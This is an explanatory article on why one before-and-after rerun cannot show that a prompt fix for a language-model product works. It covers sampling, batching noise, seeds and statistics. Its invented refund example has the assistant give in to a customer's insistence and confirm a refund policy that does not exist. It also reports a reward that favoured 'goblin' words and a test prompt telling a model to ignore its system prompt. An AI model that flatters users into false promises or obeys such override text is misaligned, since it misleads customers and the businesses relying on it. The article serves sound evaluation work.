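# Testing a prompt-based fix with a single controlled rerun: what one paired comparison can and cannot establish

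## What a single controlled rerun is

A single controlled rerun is a quick test of a change to a language model's instructions. A language model is a program that generates text in response to text. Companies build products on these models largely by writing instructions in ordinary language about the product's purpose and rules. When a conversation goes wrong, someone often adds a sentence to the instructions, sends the same messages again and checks whether the failure recurs. If it doesn't, they may be tempted to keep the sentence without further testing.

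The added sentence is a prompt-based fix, a change to the model's input text meant to stop an unwanted behaviour without retraining. Retraining adjusts the model's numerical parameters, which many product teams cannot do because they only have access to the model through a provider's interface.

Interviews with people who build language-model products suggest that prompt-based fixes and small, informal checks go together. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, spoke to five practitioners working on products such as banking chatbots and call-centre summaries. Most preferred prompting to retraining because it was fast and cheap ("if we could fix it with prompting, we did", one recalled), and they usually checked a small change by reading a handful of outputs. Among the twenty developers in *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024), by Liang, Lin and colleagues, one ran a prompt by hand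 on three or four examples, and on 50 to 100 once a proper evaluation was in place. Liang and colleagues also cite *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), by Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, for a similar lack of systematic testing among ten people who built chatbots by prompting. These samples are too small to show how common the habit is.

Twelve of the nineteen practitioners who spoke to van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) for *Results-Actionability Gap* begin with "vibe checks", unstructured tries that come before any formal measurement. The researchers regard these checks as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems. A single rerun is useful as a first check because it takes a minute and can expose a fix that plainly does not work, but one good result is not enough to justify keeping the fix. Several developers told Liang and colleagues that their prompt changes had left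 the error in place, and some said their changes had introduced new errors.

### An invented example: the 30-day refund

A hypothetical online shop has a customer assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant's instructions include the line "Customers can return an item for a refund within 30 days of delivery." A customer whose kettle arrived 45 days ago opens a chat.

In the first message, the customer asks how to return the kettle for a refund, and the model replies that the 30 days have passed. In the second, the customer claims that the refund period is 60 days, and the model restates the 30-day limit. In the third, the customer writes that a friend got a refund from the same shop after seven weeks and that this is unfair. The model expresses regret, repeats the limit and suggests trying the manufacturer's guarantee. In the fourth, the customer insists that the period is and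 always has been 60 days, and wants confirmation now. This time the model apologizes for the confusion and confirms the refund under a 60-day limit that does not exist.

An employee of the shop, the tester from here on, reads the conversation and adds one sentence at the end of the instructions:

> Never agree to a refund after 30 days, even if the customer keeps insisting.

The tester then opens a new chat with the same model and settings and resends the customer's four messages word for word. The fourth reply now keeps to 30 days. This is a controlled rerun, a new run of the same prompts on the same model and settings with only the fix added.

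The tester also needs a rule for what counts as a failure. In this example, a run fails if any of the first four replies grants or promises a refund outside the 30 days, and passes otherwise.

### What goes into each reply

The shop's standing instructions are the system prompt, which the application places before the conversation and customers normally do not see. Each customer message is a user turn. The prompt sequence is the system prompt followed by the user turns in order.

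A model writes a reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. Product teams can adjust sampling through two usual settings, which van der Maden and colleagues explain in a footnote. Temperature controls how random the draw is, and top-p limits it to the most probable tokens, those whose probabilities together reach a chosen level *p*. With sampling switched on, the same input can produce different replies on different runs, which is called run-to-run variance.

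The model computes each reply from the text in its context window, which is the limited amount of text it can process at once. In a short chat, that text is the system prompt plus every earlier message and reply. The added sentence is therefore part of the input for all four replies, although the tester wrote it with the fourth in mind. If the second reply differs in the rerun, the third and fourth are also based on a different conversation.

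### Arms, pairs and the effect of the fix

The comparison has two conditions, called arms. The baseline arm is the prompt sequence without the fix, and the fixed arm is the same sequence with it. One baseline run and one fixed run of the same prompt sequence form a pair.

Each run ends in a pass or a fail, but the tester wants to know the failure rate, which is the probability that a given prompt sequence in a given arm produces the failure on a fresh run. The tester needs a rate because an instruction in a prompt, such as the shop's new sentence, makes some outputs more likely and others less likely but rarely rules any out. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) sets out seven prompt rules for removing the first person and other human-sounding language from a model's output, and cautions that such rules "shift the output distribution but do not guarantee compliance".

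The effect of the fix is the difference between the two rates:

effect of the fix = failure rate in the baseline arm − failure rate in the fixed arm

Suppose that, over a very long series of runs, the refund conversation would fail 40 times in 100 without the sentence and 10 times in 100 with it. The effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. A positive effect means the fix prevents failures, and a negative effect means it causes them. A single pair of runs cannot show an effect of 0.30, because if a fail scores 1 and a pass scores 0, the difference between two runs is always 1, 0 or −1.

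### The four outcomes of a pair

Each run can pass or fail, so a pair has four possible outcomes, and it is easy to draw a conclusion from each.

| Baseline run | Fixed run | Difference | What the tester may be tempted to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | 1 | The sentence cured the problem, so keep it |
| Fail | Fail | 0 | The sentence does nothing, so rewrite it |
| Pass | Pass | 0 | The original failure was a one-off and needs no fix |
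| Pass | Fail | −1 | The sentence made matters worse, so take it out |

People trust a fail-then-pass result largely because of its use in ordinary software testing. *ADAPT* (2026) describes a tool that writes tests for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A test is "fail-to-pass" if it fails on the version before the change and passes on the version after it. The tool's developers treat this as a strong sign that the test has caught what the change did, although they add a manual review to confirm it. The inference depends on the program doing the same thing each time it gets the same input, as most conventional programs do. Some software tests are flaky, passing and failing with no change in the code, but Liang and colleagues point out that programmers can often identify the cause, such as the order in which the tests ran. With a language model, they have much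 less information for finding the cause. A tester who applies the fail-to-pass standard to prompts can't assume that the same input will produce the same output, which is the assumption that made the result convincing for code.

The other outcomes are just as hard to interpret. After fail/fail, a tester might discard a useful sentence that cuts the failure rate from 90% to 50%, because half of the runs that include it still fail. Pass/pass doesn't show whether the fix had any effect, since the run without it also passed. A tester may attribute pass/fail to bad luck because the result is unwelcome, but luck could also explain fail/pass.

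### An old failure or a fresh baseline run

Testers can make a paired comparison in two ways, which are easy to confuse. The shop's tester compared the customer's original conversation, which had already failed, with one new run that included the fix. The tester could instead have run the four messages twice that day, once without the new sentence and once with it, and compared the results.

When the old conversation serves as the baseline, the tester already knows that the baseline run failed, because that failure is the reason for the test. The only possible results are therefore fail/pass and fail/fail. This excludes pass/pass and pass/fail, which would suggest that the old prompt often works, and so biases the comparison in favour of the fix.

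The old conversation may also differ from the rerun in ways nobody recorded. The provider may have updated the model since, or a colleague may have changed a setting. One developer told Liang and colleagues that a minor change of model version "broke almost everything" in the team's prompts. If the provider updated the model between the customer's complaint and the test, the rerun was not controlled, however carefully the tester copied the messages.

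A fresh baseline run takes four more messages. If it fails, the tester learns that the failure can still occur under today's conditions. If it passes, the tester has seen the failure go away without any fix, which a comparison with the old conversation could not have shown. Two fresh runs are still a very small sample, but either one could have passed or failed when the test began.

### OpenAI's instruction about goblins

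Large AI companies use prompt-based fixes too. In April 2026, people noticed an odd line in the instructions OpenAI had published for Codex, its coding assistant. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the line begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and makes an exception only for creatures unmistakably relevant to the user's query. The line appears twice in the prompt.

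OpenAI published the explanation on April 29 in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Its models had increasingly used creatures in their metaphors since GPT-5.1, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to its training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for that personality tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

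OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data for creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. When employees began testing that model in Codex, they saw goblins in its output again. To mitigate the problem, OpenAI added the instruction to the prompt, which it could do even though the model's training had started with the fault in it.

OpenAI gave figures on the cause, but none in that post on how well the instruction worked. It reported no test of the instruction there, neither a count of creature words with and without the line nor a single before-and-after example. It may have run tests that it didn't publish. It did publish a command that starts Codex after deleting every line of the instructions that contains the word "goblins", which anyone who wants to make the comparison can use as the baseline arm.

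Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* relays an outside observation that GPT-5.5 produced more creature words on LMArena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. No instruction against those words was in place there, so the observation provides a baseline but no output with the fix applied to compare it with.

The LessWrong post *goblin mode 24 hours later* reports tests of several GPT models on short questions, first with no system prompt and then with the Codex one, with ten runs of most questions in each condition. When asked what it would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in none of the ten runs under either condition. Any pair of those runs, one from each condition, would have shown a pass both without and with the Codex prompt, even though the model's developer had confirmed the problem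 in Codex.

Another question asked for a creature beginning with G and told the model to ignore its system prompt. GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" in five of ten runs without the Codex prompt and in one of ten with it. If "goblin" counts as a failure, a tester who took one run from each condition could have seen any of the four combinations of pass and fail. GPT-5.4 changed in the opposite direction, from no goblins in ten runs without the prompt to three in ten with it, even though the prompt forbids them. Even the clearest drop in these results cannot be attributed to the line forbidding goblins, because the author switched the entire Codex prompt on and off, including all its other instructions.

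The shop's tester changed only one sentence, which is better, but has just one old failure and one pass to compare. The pass might be chance, since the fourth reply might have kept to 30 days without the new sentence, as the first three had. If it was not chance, the cause could be the fix, or an earlier reply that came out differently and changed the rest of the conversation. The next customer also will not type the same four messages. One may claim that a manager has already approved the refund. Another may write on day 31 about a kettle that arrived broken, and the shop might not want the new sentence to apply in that case.

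## Why the same prompt can give different answers

The shop's tester saw the prompt fail, added a sentence, and saw it pass. But replies can change even when the prompt stays the same, so the tester needs to know how often that happens before crediting the sentence. Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks each word partly at random. The rest comes from the computers that run the model, and it can remain even after a tester turns off the random choice.

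### Sampling and temperature

For each token it writes, a model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens *j*)

Here zᵢ is the score of token *i* and T is the temperature. Dividing the scores by a small T widens the gaps between them, so the highest-scoring token gets a larger share of the probability.

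Suppose the fourth reply in the refund conversation must start with one of three words. "Unfortunately" leads to a refusal, "Yes" leads to the false 60-day promise, and "Let" leads to an offer to look up the policy, which counts as a pass. The model gives them scores of 2.30, 2.08 and 0.69.

| Temperature | "Unfortunately" | "Yes" | "Let" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
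| 0.2 | 75% | 25% | 0.02% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the assistant makes the false promise in 40 runs out of 100, and at 0.2 it does so in 25. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at temperature 0. Instead, the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. "Yes" then never appears, even though its score is only slightly below the highest.

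Temperature changes how far apart the probabilities are, but not their order. A low setting therefore makes replies more consistent without making them more correct. If "Yes" had scored 2.31 instead of 2.08, greedy decoding would have started the reply with the false promise every time.

How much sampling changes a reply also depends on the question. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent three clinical prompts 20 times each to two small open models. With sampling on, the two open-ended prompts, one about a treatment and one about the most urgent action for a patient, produced between 14 and 20 different replies. The third, which only asked for a number from a medical note, produced one reply from one model and three different replies from the other. The refund customer's fourth message is more open-ended than a request for a number, because the assistant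 can apologize, refuse, offer to check or give in.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same reply

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A model's scores come from very many sums like this, computed on processors that split the work into parallel parts.

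Providers usually process several requests together, as a batch, to make full use of the hardware. The order of the additions can differ between runs because it depends on the size and contents of the batch. Another user's request arriving at the same time can therefore change the last digits of the scores in the shop's conversation.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's token probabilities vary between runs of the same prompt. They ran ten exam questions 50 times on each of four open models, with other questions in the same batch, and compared the probabilities up to the point where the texts first differed. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The noticeable changes were in tokens with a probability between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. Larger batches produced more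 variation, while the type of processor made little difference.

The scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but only some probabilities moved noticeably because of how softmax converts scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, the probability of the first depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, widening the gap by 0.05 in the first token's favor raises its probability from 50% to about 51.2%. If the first token already leads by 5 points, the same change raises its probability from 99.33% to 99.36%.

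Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, so rounding can change the reply only where two tokens nearly tie. In the table above, "Unfortunately" leads "Yes" by 0.22, which is probably too much for rounding to reverse. If the lead were 0.01, a rounding difference of 0.02 could turn the refusal into a promise. A long reply has many places where a near-tie could occur, and a different token at any one of them can change the text that follows.

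Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether this happens to whole replies. They ran their three prompts on both models at temperature 0, with and without a fixed random seed, producing twelve sets of 20 replies. When the machine handled one request at a time, the replies within each set were identical. When they sent one to three other requests alongside, four of the twelve sets contained two or three different replies. Replies to the prompt that asked for a number never varied within a set. The different replies to the question about the most urgent action still named the same action, so in this small test batching affected the wording more than the advice. The shop's assistant runs on a provider's servers, where the tester has no control over the other traffic.

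Engineers can reduce this noise. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 makes results more stable, but this takes twice the memory. Another remedy is batch-invariant inference, in which the software does the arithmetic for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab discussed the problem in a 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) cites that post for the effect of rounding and batch size at temperature 0.

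Batch-invariant inference can rule out other people's traffic as the cause of a difference between two runs. If nothing else varies either, a tester who repeats the baseline at temperature 0 will get the same reply each time. But the run with the fix has a different prompt, and any added text changes the scores a little. If "Unfortunately" and "Yes" were nearly tied, a sentence about delivery times might also have led to a refusal. The baseline's fail and the fix's pass would both be perfectly repeatable, but the tester still wouldn't know whether the new sentence would work if the customer had phrased one message differently.

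None of this helps if the provider changes the model. Customers often reach a hosted model through an alias, and Singh and Vempati (2026) caution in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* that the model behind an alias may change over time. Fu and colleagues also cite work on detecting whether a provider has quietly substituted a cheaper or less precise version. Using a dated version, where the provider offers one, reduces the risk that the model changes between two runs, but the provider may still change the hardware or software that serves it without the tester knowing.

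### How one token changes the later turns

A different word early on matters because the model generates new text based on what it has already written. Suppose that in its second reply, the assistant writes "the refund period is 30 days" in one run and "normally 30 days" in another. In both runs, the customer mentions in the third message that a friend got a refund after seven weeks. In the second run, "normally" allows for exceptions, and the friend's refund looks like one. By the fourth reply, the probability of "Yes" may be well above or below 40%, even though the customer's messages are the same in both runs.

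Bjarnason and colleagues found a real case of this in coding agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as file search. They ran one model twice at temperature 0 on the same programming task. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

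Such splits usually came early. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, half of the differing pairs of runs had split by the fifth token at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the median split came at token 56, still near the start of runs that often last for thousands of tokens. A difference can also grow in the refund conversation, because each reply depends on the earlier text, but the shop assistant gives only four short replies. An agent's runs have more opportunities to diverge because every tool result also feeds back into the text.

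### What fixing the random seed achieves

When software samples, it uses a starting number, called the seed, to compute a sequence of numbers that only look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so if the prompt, the model, the settings and the arithmetic also stay the same, the reply will be the same too. Being able to reproduce a reply is useful for showing a colleague a failure or finding the word where a reply went wrong.

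However, repeating a run with the same seed does not add evidence about the failure rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues call five such runs "one draw repeated", so if the shop's tester gets five passes with the same seed, they count as one. A seed also does not control rounding, since two of the four sets of replies that varied under batching had a fixed seed.

In a very simple case, using the same seed in both arms makes a pair fairer, because both arms get the same random draw. Suppose the first word settles the whole reply, and the software picks it by drawing a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1 without the fix, a number below 0.50 gives "Unfortunately", one from 0.50 to 0.90 gives "Yes", and anything higher gives "Let". Suppose the fix raises the probability of "Unfortunately" to 80% and cuts that of "Yes" to 10%. Then only numbers from 0.80 to 0.90 give "Yes".

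A seed that produces 0.60 gives a fail without the sentence and a pass with it. A seed that produces 0.85 gives two fails, and one that produces 0.30 gives two passes. Adding the sentence never turns a pass into a fail. Over many seeds, 30% of the pairs are fail/pass, which matches the effect of the fix. If each arm used its own random number, 36% of pairs would be fail/pass and 6% would be pass/fail. The average difference would still be 0.30, but individual pairs would vary more.

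Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, turned this idea into a method for comparing models. They give two models the same prompt and the same random numbers, and they use a sampler with a useful property: if it picks a word, it would still pick that word after a change that made the word more probable. In practice, this comes down to running both models with the same seed. They show that sharing the random numbers leaves the average difference between the models as it was, and they relate the spread of the differences under the two methods:

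variance with separate draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same draws. In the refund example with one decisive word, the variance is 0.33 with separate draws and 0.21 with shared ones, so the tester would need about 36% fewer pairs for the same precision. Corvelo Benz and colleagues report reductions of up to 75% in tests of several models on exam questions, school mathematics and programming tasks.

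Their experiments compared different models on the same prompt, whereas the shop's tester is comparing two prompts on one model. The equation holds in both cases, but the saving depends on the covariance. Their proof that the covariance is positive covers only one-token answers, and only when the models choose between two fixed answers or are sufficiently similar. Their tests suggest that the benefit can extend to longer answers, but it is likely to fade once the two replies diverge. The twelfth random number may then determine the number of days in one reply and a word of apology in the other, so a seed that was lucky for one arm is little evidence of luck in the other.

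If a tester runs a single pair of prompts with the same seed, arithmetic and model version, any difference between the replies must come from the added text, because nothing else changed. This does not show that the fix lowers the failure rate. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation or capital letters substantially altered how well models performed, even though the meaning stayed the same. Adding only a comma could therefore produce the same change from fail to pass with the same seed.

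### How much identical runs differ in practice

An A/A comparison, which compares two identical arms, is the direct way to find out how much chance contributes. Neither arm includes the fix, so any difference between them must come from something else. The shop's tester could run one by sending the customer's four messages twice, both times with the old system prompt.

*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) tests a tool that inspects a web application after a coding agent has failed a task and gives the agent feedback for a second attempt. The experiment ran the agent on the same web-development tasks once with the tool and once without. The tool does nothing until the first attempt has failed, so the first attempts in the two runs form a large A/A comparison, made under identical conditions with the same model at temperature 0. Even so, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed on the first attempt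 in one run and failed it in the other. With a second model, 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%) had different first-attempt results.

Yang and colleagues attribute the flips to the timing of tools rather than to sampling. Their logs show test servers that started too slowly in one run, commands that timed out and file lists that arrived in a different order. These explanations are plausible, but the logs don't rule out a contribution from the models. The researchers used the models through providers' interfaces, where batching could also have changed the output.

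The design also let one small difference affect many results. Each project consisted of 20 tasks in a fixed order, and if the agent failed a task twice, it skipped the rest of the project. In one project, the first run passed seven tasks on the first attempt and the second run passed none of them, perhaps because of a single early difference. The 113 flips were therefore not all independent. The shop shouldn't expect 11.5% of its own conversations to flip, because its assistant uses no tools and has no such stopping rule.

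Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation by testing three models on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real programming problems with automatic tests. They ran each model at two temperature settings, one of them 0, and in two agent programs. They tested each of these twelve combinations on all the problems ten times. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of problems solved. Setting the temperature to 0 did not clearly reduce the variation. For one model and agent program, lowering the temperature from 0.6 to 0 raised the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points.

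Singh and Vempati obtained steadier averages. Their benchmark asks models to write or check input for particle-physics software, in a single reply and without tools, and a program marks the results. They ran the 28 main tasks five times on each of ten models on their own workstation, using each model's default settings. The average mark, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of only 0.0126, and the number of tasks each model passed varied by at most three. These totals alone do not show whether one run per task is enough.

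### Why a steady average can hide unsteady items

The same three experiments look much less steady task by task.

| Experiment | Variation in the average | Variation in single tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: one agent, two runs, temperature 0 | Passed 18.0% of tasks at the first attempt in one run, 16.4% in the other | 113 of 980 tasks flipped |
| Bjarnason and colleagues: DeepSWE-preview in one agent program, ten runs, temperature 1 | Solved 34.4% on average, standard deviation 1.5 points | In five attempts, 52.9% of tasks solved at least once, 15.5% every time |
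| Singh and Vempati: ten models, five runs, default settings | Standard deviation of 0.0126 in the average mark | 49 of 280 combinations of model and task changed between pass and fail |

The last column doesn't rank the systems by stability, since a task has more chances to change in five runs than in two. Bellibatlu and colleagues make this point about their own measurements. They recommend comparing studies by the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which doesn't grow just because there are more runs.

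Averages stay steady because the changes largely cancel out. In the DeepSWE-preview example, about 37% of the tasks, or 185 of 500, had mixed results across five attempts. Even if each of those 185 tasks were a fair coin toss and the outcomes of all the others were certain, the number solved would have a standard deviation of only √(185 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7 tasks. That is 1.4% of the 500, close to the 1.5 points the researchers observed.

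A single pair can't average out variation between runs. If the refund conversation is one of the unsteady ones, its result can change from fail to pass even if the new sentence has no effect and the assistant's average over a thousand conversations never moves by more than a point. If it is one of the steady ones, the same change is much more informative. The shop can't tell which it is from an average over other conversations, so the tester has to rerun this conversation without the sentence to see whether it ever passes. How much the fix's effect differs between conversations is a separate question.

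A model can act differently from one run to the next and still get the same pass or fail verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues had a model place medical orders in a simulated record system, running each task five times with identical input. With sampling on, one model issued different orders across the five runs in all 43 tasks where it ordered anything. In 22 of those tasks, the benchmark's verdict was the same every time. In one task, the model recorded the same blood pressure as "118/77" under one code, as 118 under a second code, and as 77 under that second code.

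The shop's rule for a failure is also coarse. One run might end with "I'm afraid the limit is 30 days", and another with "The limit is 30 days, but a manager can sometimes make an exception". Both runs pass because neither reply grants or promises a refund, but the second gives the customer a possible exception to insist on in a fifth message.

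## What one failure and one pass say about failure rates

The tester now has one failure without the new sentence and one pass with it. The pass shows that the assistant can get through the customer's four messages without a false promise. But one run gives very little information about how often it does, because the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next.

### What a single run can prove

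If the tester judged the run correctly, one pass with the new sentence proves that the assistant can keep to 30 days against this customer, and one failure would have proved that the sentence does not always work. But the shop needs to know how often the assistant fails. An assistant that fails 1% of the time could have produced this pass, and so could one that fails 60% of the time. If 1,000 customers argued in this way, the first would make about 10 false promises and the second about 600.

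Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, give similar advice to social scientists who use language models in research. They argue that a single success is enough to show a potential capacity, even in an unstable model, but that a single failure does not show that the capacity is missing. The task may be too hard for the chosen model or for any language model, the model's training may make it refuse or distort its answer, or the prompt may be poor. In the refund conversation, the first three replies stated the limit correctly, so the assistant was clearly able to do so.

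Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, is more cautious about successes. He warns that one success is not strong evidence that a model can do a task in general, especially if someone picked the example for a demonstration, and mentions the well-known case of GPT-4 writing graphics code that drew a unicorn. A model may also have memorized an example or a trick that does not work in other cases. The two positions are compatible, because Argyle and colleagues ask whether a model can do something at all, while Bowman asks whether it can do it reliably.

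The first success at a new ability is informative, but the first pass after a prompt-based fix may not be, because the old prompt might also have passed on another run. Bowman observes that a model often fails at a task, succeeds after someone rewords the request, and then keeps succeeding on similar tasks. This gives the tester some reason for hope, but that pattern is about a success rate, and the tester has seen only one success.

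### The argument from one failure and one pass

The conversation failed without the sentence and passed with it, but the tester needs further steps to conclude that the sentence works.

1. The conversation failed without the sentence.
2. The same customer messages passed with the sentence.
3. The model, the settings and the rest of the system prompt were the same both times.
4. Without the sentence, the second run would have failed too.
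5. Therefore, the sentence made the second run pass.
6. A sentence that makes one run pass makes failures rarer in general.
7. Therefore, the sentence works.

The tester saw one run fail without the added sentence and one pass with it, with the other inputs unchanged. Crediting the sentence for the pass assumes that the second run would have failed without it, which nobody observed. The two runs used different random draws, so the old prompt could also have passed the second time. If its failure rate is 40%, it would pass about 60 of 100 such reruns. The assumption is safe only if the old prompt fails nearly every time, which one failure cannot establish.

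One pair of runs is also weak evidence about runs in general. Even if both runs had used the same seed and the same arithmetic, so that only the added text could explain the different results, that text might change nothing with other seeds or might turn a pass into a failure.

Saying the fix "works" is also vague, because it can mean that failures become rarer, that they stop, or that they are rare enough for the shop to accept. A sentence added to the prompt might cut the failure rate from 40% to 10%, but one failure in ten may still be too many for a shop that has to honor its assistant's promises.

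### How often a useless fix looks like a cure

Let p₀ be the failure rate in the baseline arm and p₁ the failure rate in the fixed arm. If the tester makes two fresh runs with separate random draws, the baseline run fails with probability p₀ and the fixed run passes with probability 1 − p₁. The runs don't affect each other, so the probabilities multiply:

chance of fail/pass = p₀ × (1 − p₁)

If a fix is useless, the failure rate *p* is the same with and without it, and the chance that the baseline run fails and the run with the fix passes is *p*(1 − *p*). This chance is highest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 25%. It falls to 9% at *p* = 0.9, because the run with the fix rarely passes, and at *p* = 0.1, because the baseline run rarely fails. For a refund conversation that fails 40% of the time, the chance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, so a useless fix would appear to work in almost one in four tests.

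The odds are worse for the comparison the shop's tester made. With the old failure as the baseline, a prompt sentence that has no effect seems to work whenever the rerun passes. If the conversation fails at rate *p*, the chance of that is 1 − *p*, which is 60% when the failure rate is 40% and drops to 10% only when the failure rate is 90%.

### When one pass is strong evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Here, one explanation is that the fix changes the failure rate from p₀ to p₁, and the other is that the fix does nothing:

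likelihood ratio = p₀(1 − p₁) ÷ p₀(1 − p₀) = (1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)

The factor p₀ in front of the brackets cancels because the baseline run is equally likely to fail under both explanations. The ratio is therefore the same whether the tester uses an old failure or a fresh baseline run that fails, provided the tester already knows the baseline rate. The table shows the result for a good fix that lowers the failure rate to 10%.

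| Baseline failure rate | Chance of fail/pass if the fix is useless | Chance of fail/pass if the fix cuts the rate to 10% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24% | 36% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 45% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 9% | 81% | 9 |
| 95% | 4.75% | 85.5% | 18 |

The tester multiplies the ratio by the odds before the test. Suppose the tester thinks the sentence is equally likely to cut the failure rate to 10% or to do nothing, so the odds are 1 to 1. With a baseline failure rate of 50%, a fail/pass result raises the odds to 1.8 to 1, a 64% probability that the sentence works. With a baseline of 95%, the odds rise to 18 to 1, or 95%. With the refund conversation's baseline of 40%, the probability rises only from 50% to 60%.

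A more effective fix would not make one pass much stronger evidence. If the added sentence removed the failure completely, p₁ would be 0 and the ratio would be 1 ÷ (1 − p₀), which is 2 at a baseline failure rate of 50%. The old prompt would already pass half the time, so one more pass would be unremarkable whatever the tester had added.

A single rerun is therefore informative when the tester already knows that the old prompt fails almost every time. If the customer's four messages had produced a false promise in nearly every earlier run, a pass right after adding the sentence would be hard to dismiss as luck. The tester can only learn how often the old prompt fails by running it repeatedly. How serious a failure looks, or how much it annoys the customer, doesn't show how often it happens.

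### What the pair implies when the baseline rate is unknown

Usually the tester doesn't know the baseline rate. Statisticians have several ways of drawing conclusions from the two results alone.

**An exact bound.** A tester can ask how high the failure rate with the sentence could be before a pass became too surprising. By the usual 95% standard, "too surprising" means a probability below 5%. The chance of a pass is 1 − p₁, so the tester keeps every rate for which

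1 − p₁ ≥ 0.05, which means p₁ ≤ 0.95

After one pass, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate with the sentence in the prompt is therefore 95%. The tester can rule out a failure rate above 95%, but not any lower rate. By the same reasoning, the one failure gives a lower bound of 5% on the baseline rate.

The pair also bounds the effect of the fix. Fail/pass is the most favorable result a pair can give, so the tester can exclude only the combinations of rates that would produce it less than 5% of the time, which are those with p₀(1 − p₁) below 0.05. Of the remaining combinations, the least favorable to the fix has a failure rate of about 22% at baseline and about 78% with the fix, since 0.22 × 0.22 is roughly 0.05. The tester therefore cannot exclude, at the 95% level, that the sentence *raised* the failure rate by about 55 percentage points. Such a large increase is unlikely, but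 it would still produce fail/pass in about one pair out of 20.

The sign test uses only discordant pairs, those in which one run passed and the other failed. If the fix does nothing, fail/pass and pass/fail each have probability *p*(1 − *p*), so a discordant pair is as likely to favor the fix as to count against it.

The test's p-value is the probability of a result at least as favorable as the observed one if the fix does nothing. For one discordant pair in the fix's favor, it is 0.5, or 1 if the tester also counts equally extreme results in the other direction. Researchers commonly require a p-value below 0.05, which a single pair cannot produce even if the fix always works. A p-value of 0.5 is therefore not evidence that the fix is useless.

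The sign test doesn't apply when a new run is compared with an old failure. The test assumes that fail/pass and pass/fail are equally likely if the fix has no effect, but pass/fail cannot occur when the first run is already known to have failed.

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. A common choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Suppose the tester uses a uniform prior for each arm and treats the two rates as unrelated.

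After one failure, high baseline rates become more plausible, in proportion to the rate itself, so the probability density of p₀ is 2p₀. After one pass, low rates become more plausible in the fixed arm, and the density of p₁ is 2(1 − p₁). The probability that p₁ lies below some value *x* is then 2*x* − *x*². The probability that the fix lowers the failure rate follows by averaging over all values of p₀:

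probability that p₁ < p₀ = ∫₀¹ 2*x*(2*x* − *x*²) d*x* = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6

The same calculation gives a probability of (1/2)² = 1/4 that the fixed prompt still fails more than half the time. Its expected failure rate is 1/3, so a tester who accepts these priors should be 83% confident that the sentence helps, but should still expect a one in three chance that the next run with it fails.

The figure of 5/6 sounds much better than a p-value of 0.5, but it depends heavily on the priors. Under these priors, before any run, the added sentence has a 50% chance of lowering the failure rate and no chance of leaving it exactly the same. The two rates are also independent, so a tester who learned that the old prompt failed 90% of the time would have no better idea of how often it would fail with one more sentence. In practice, two prompts that differ by a sentence often have similar failure rates.

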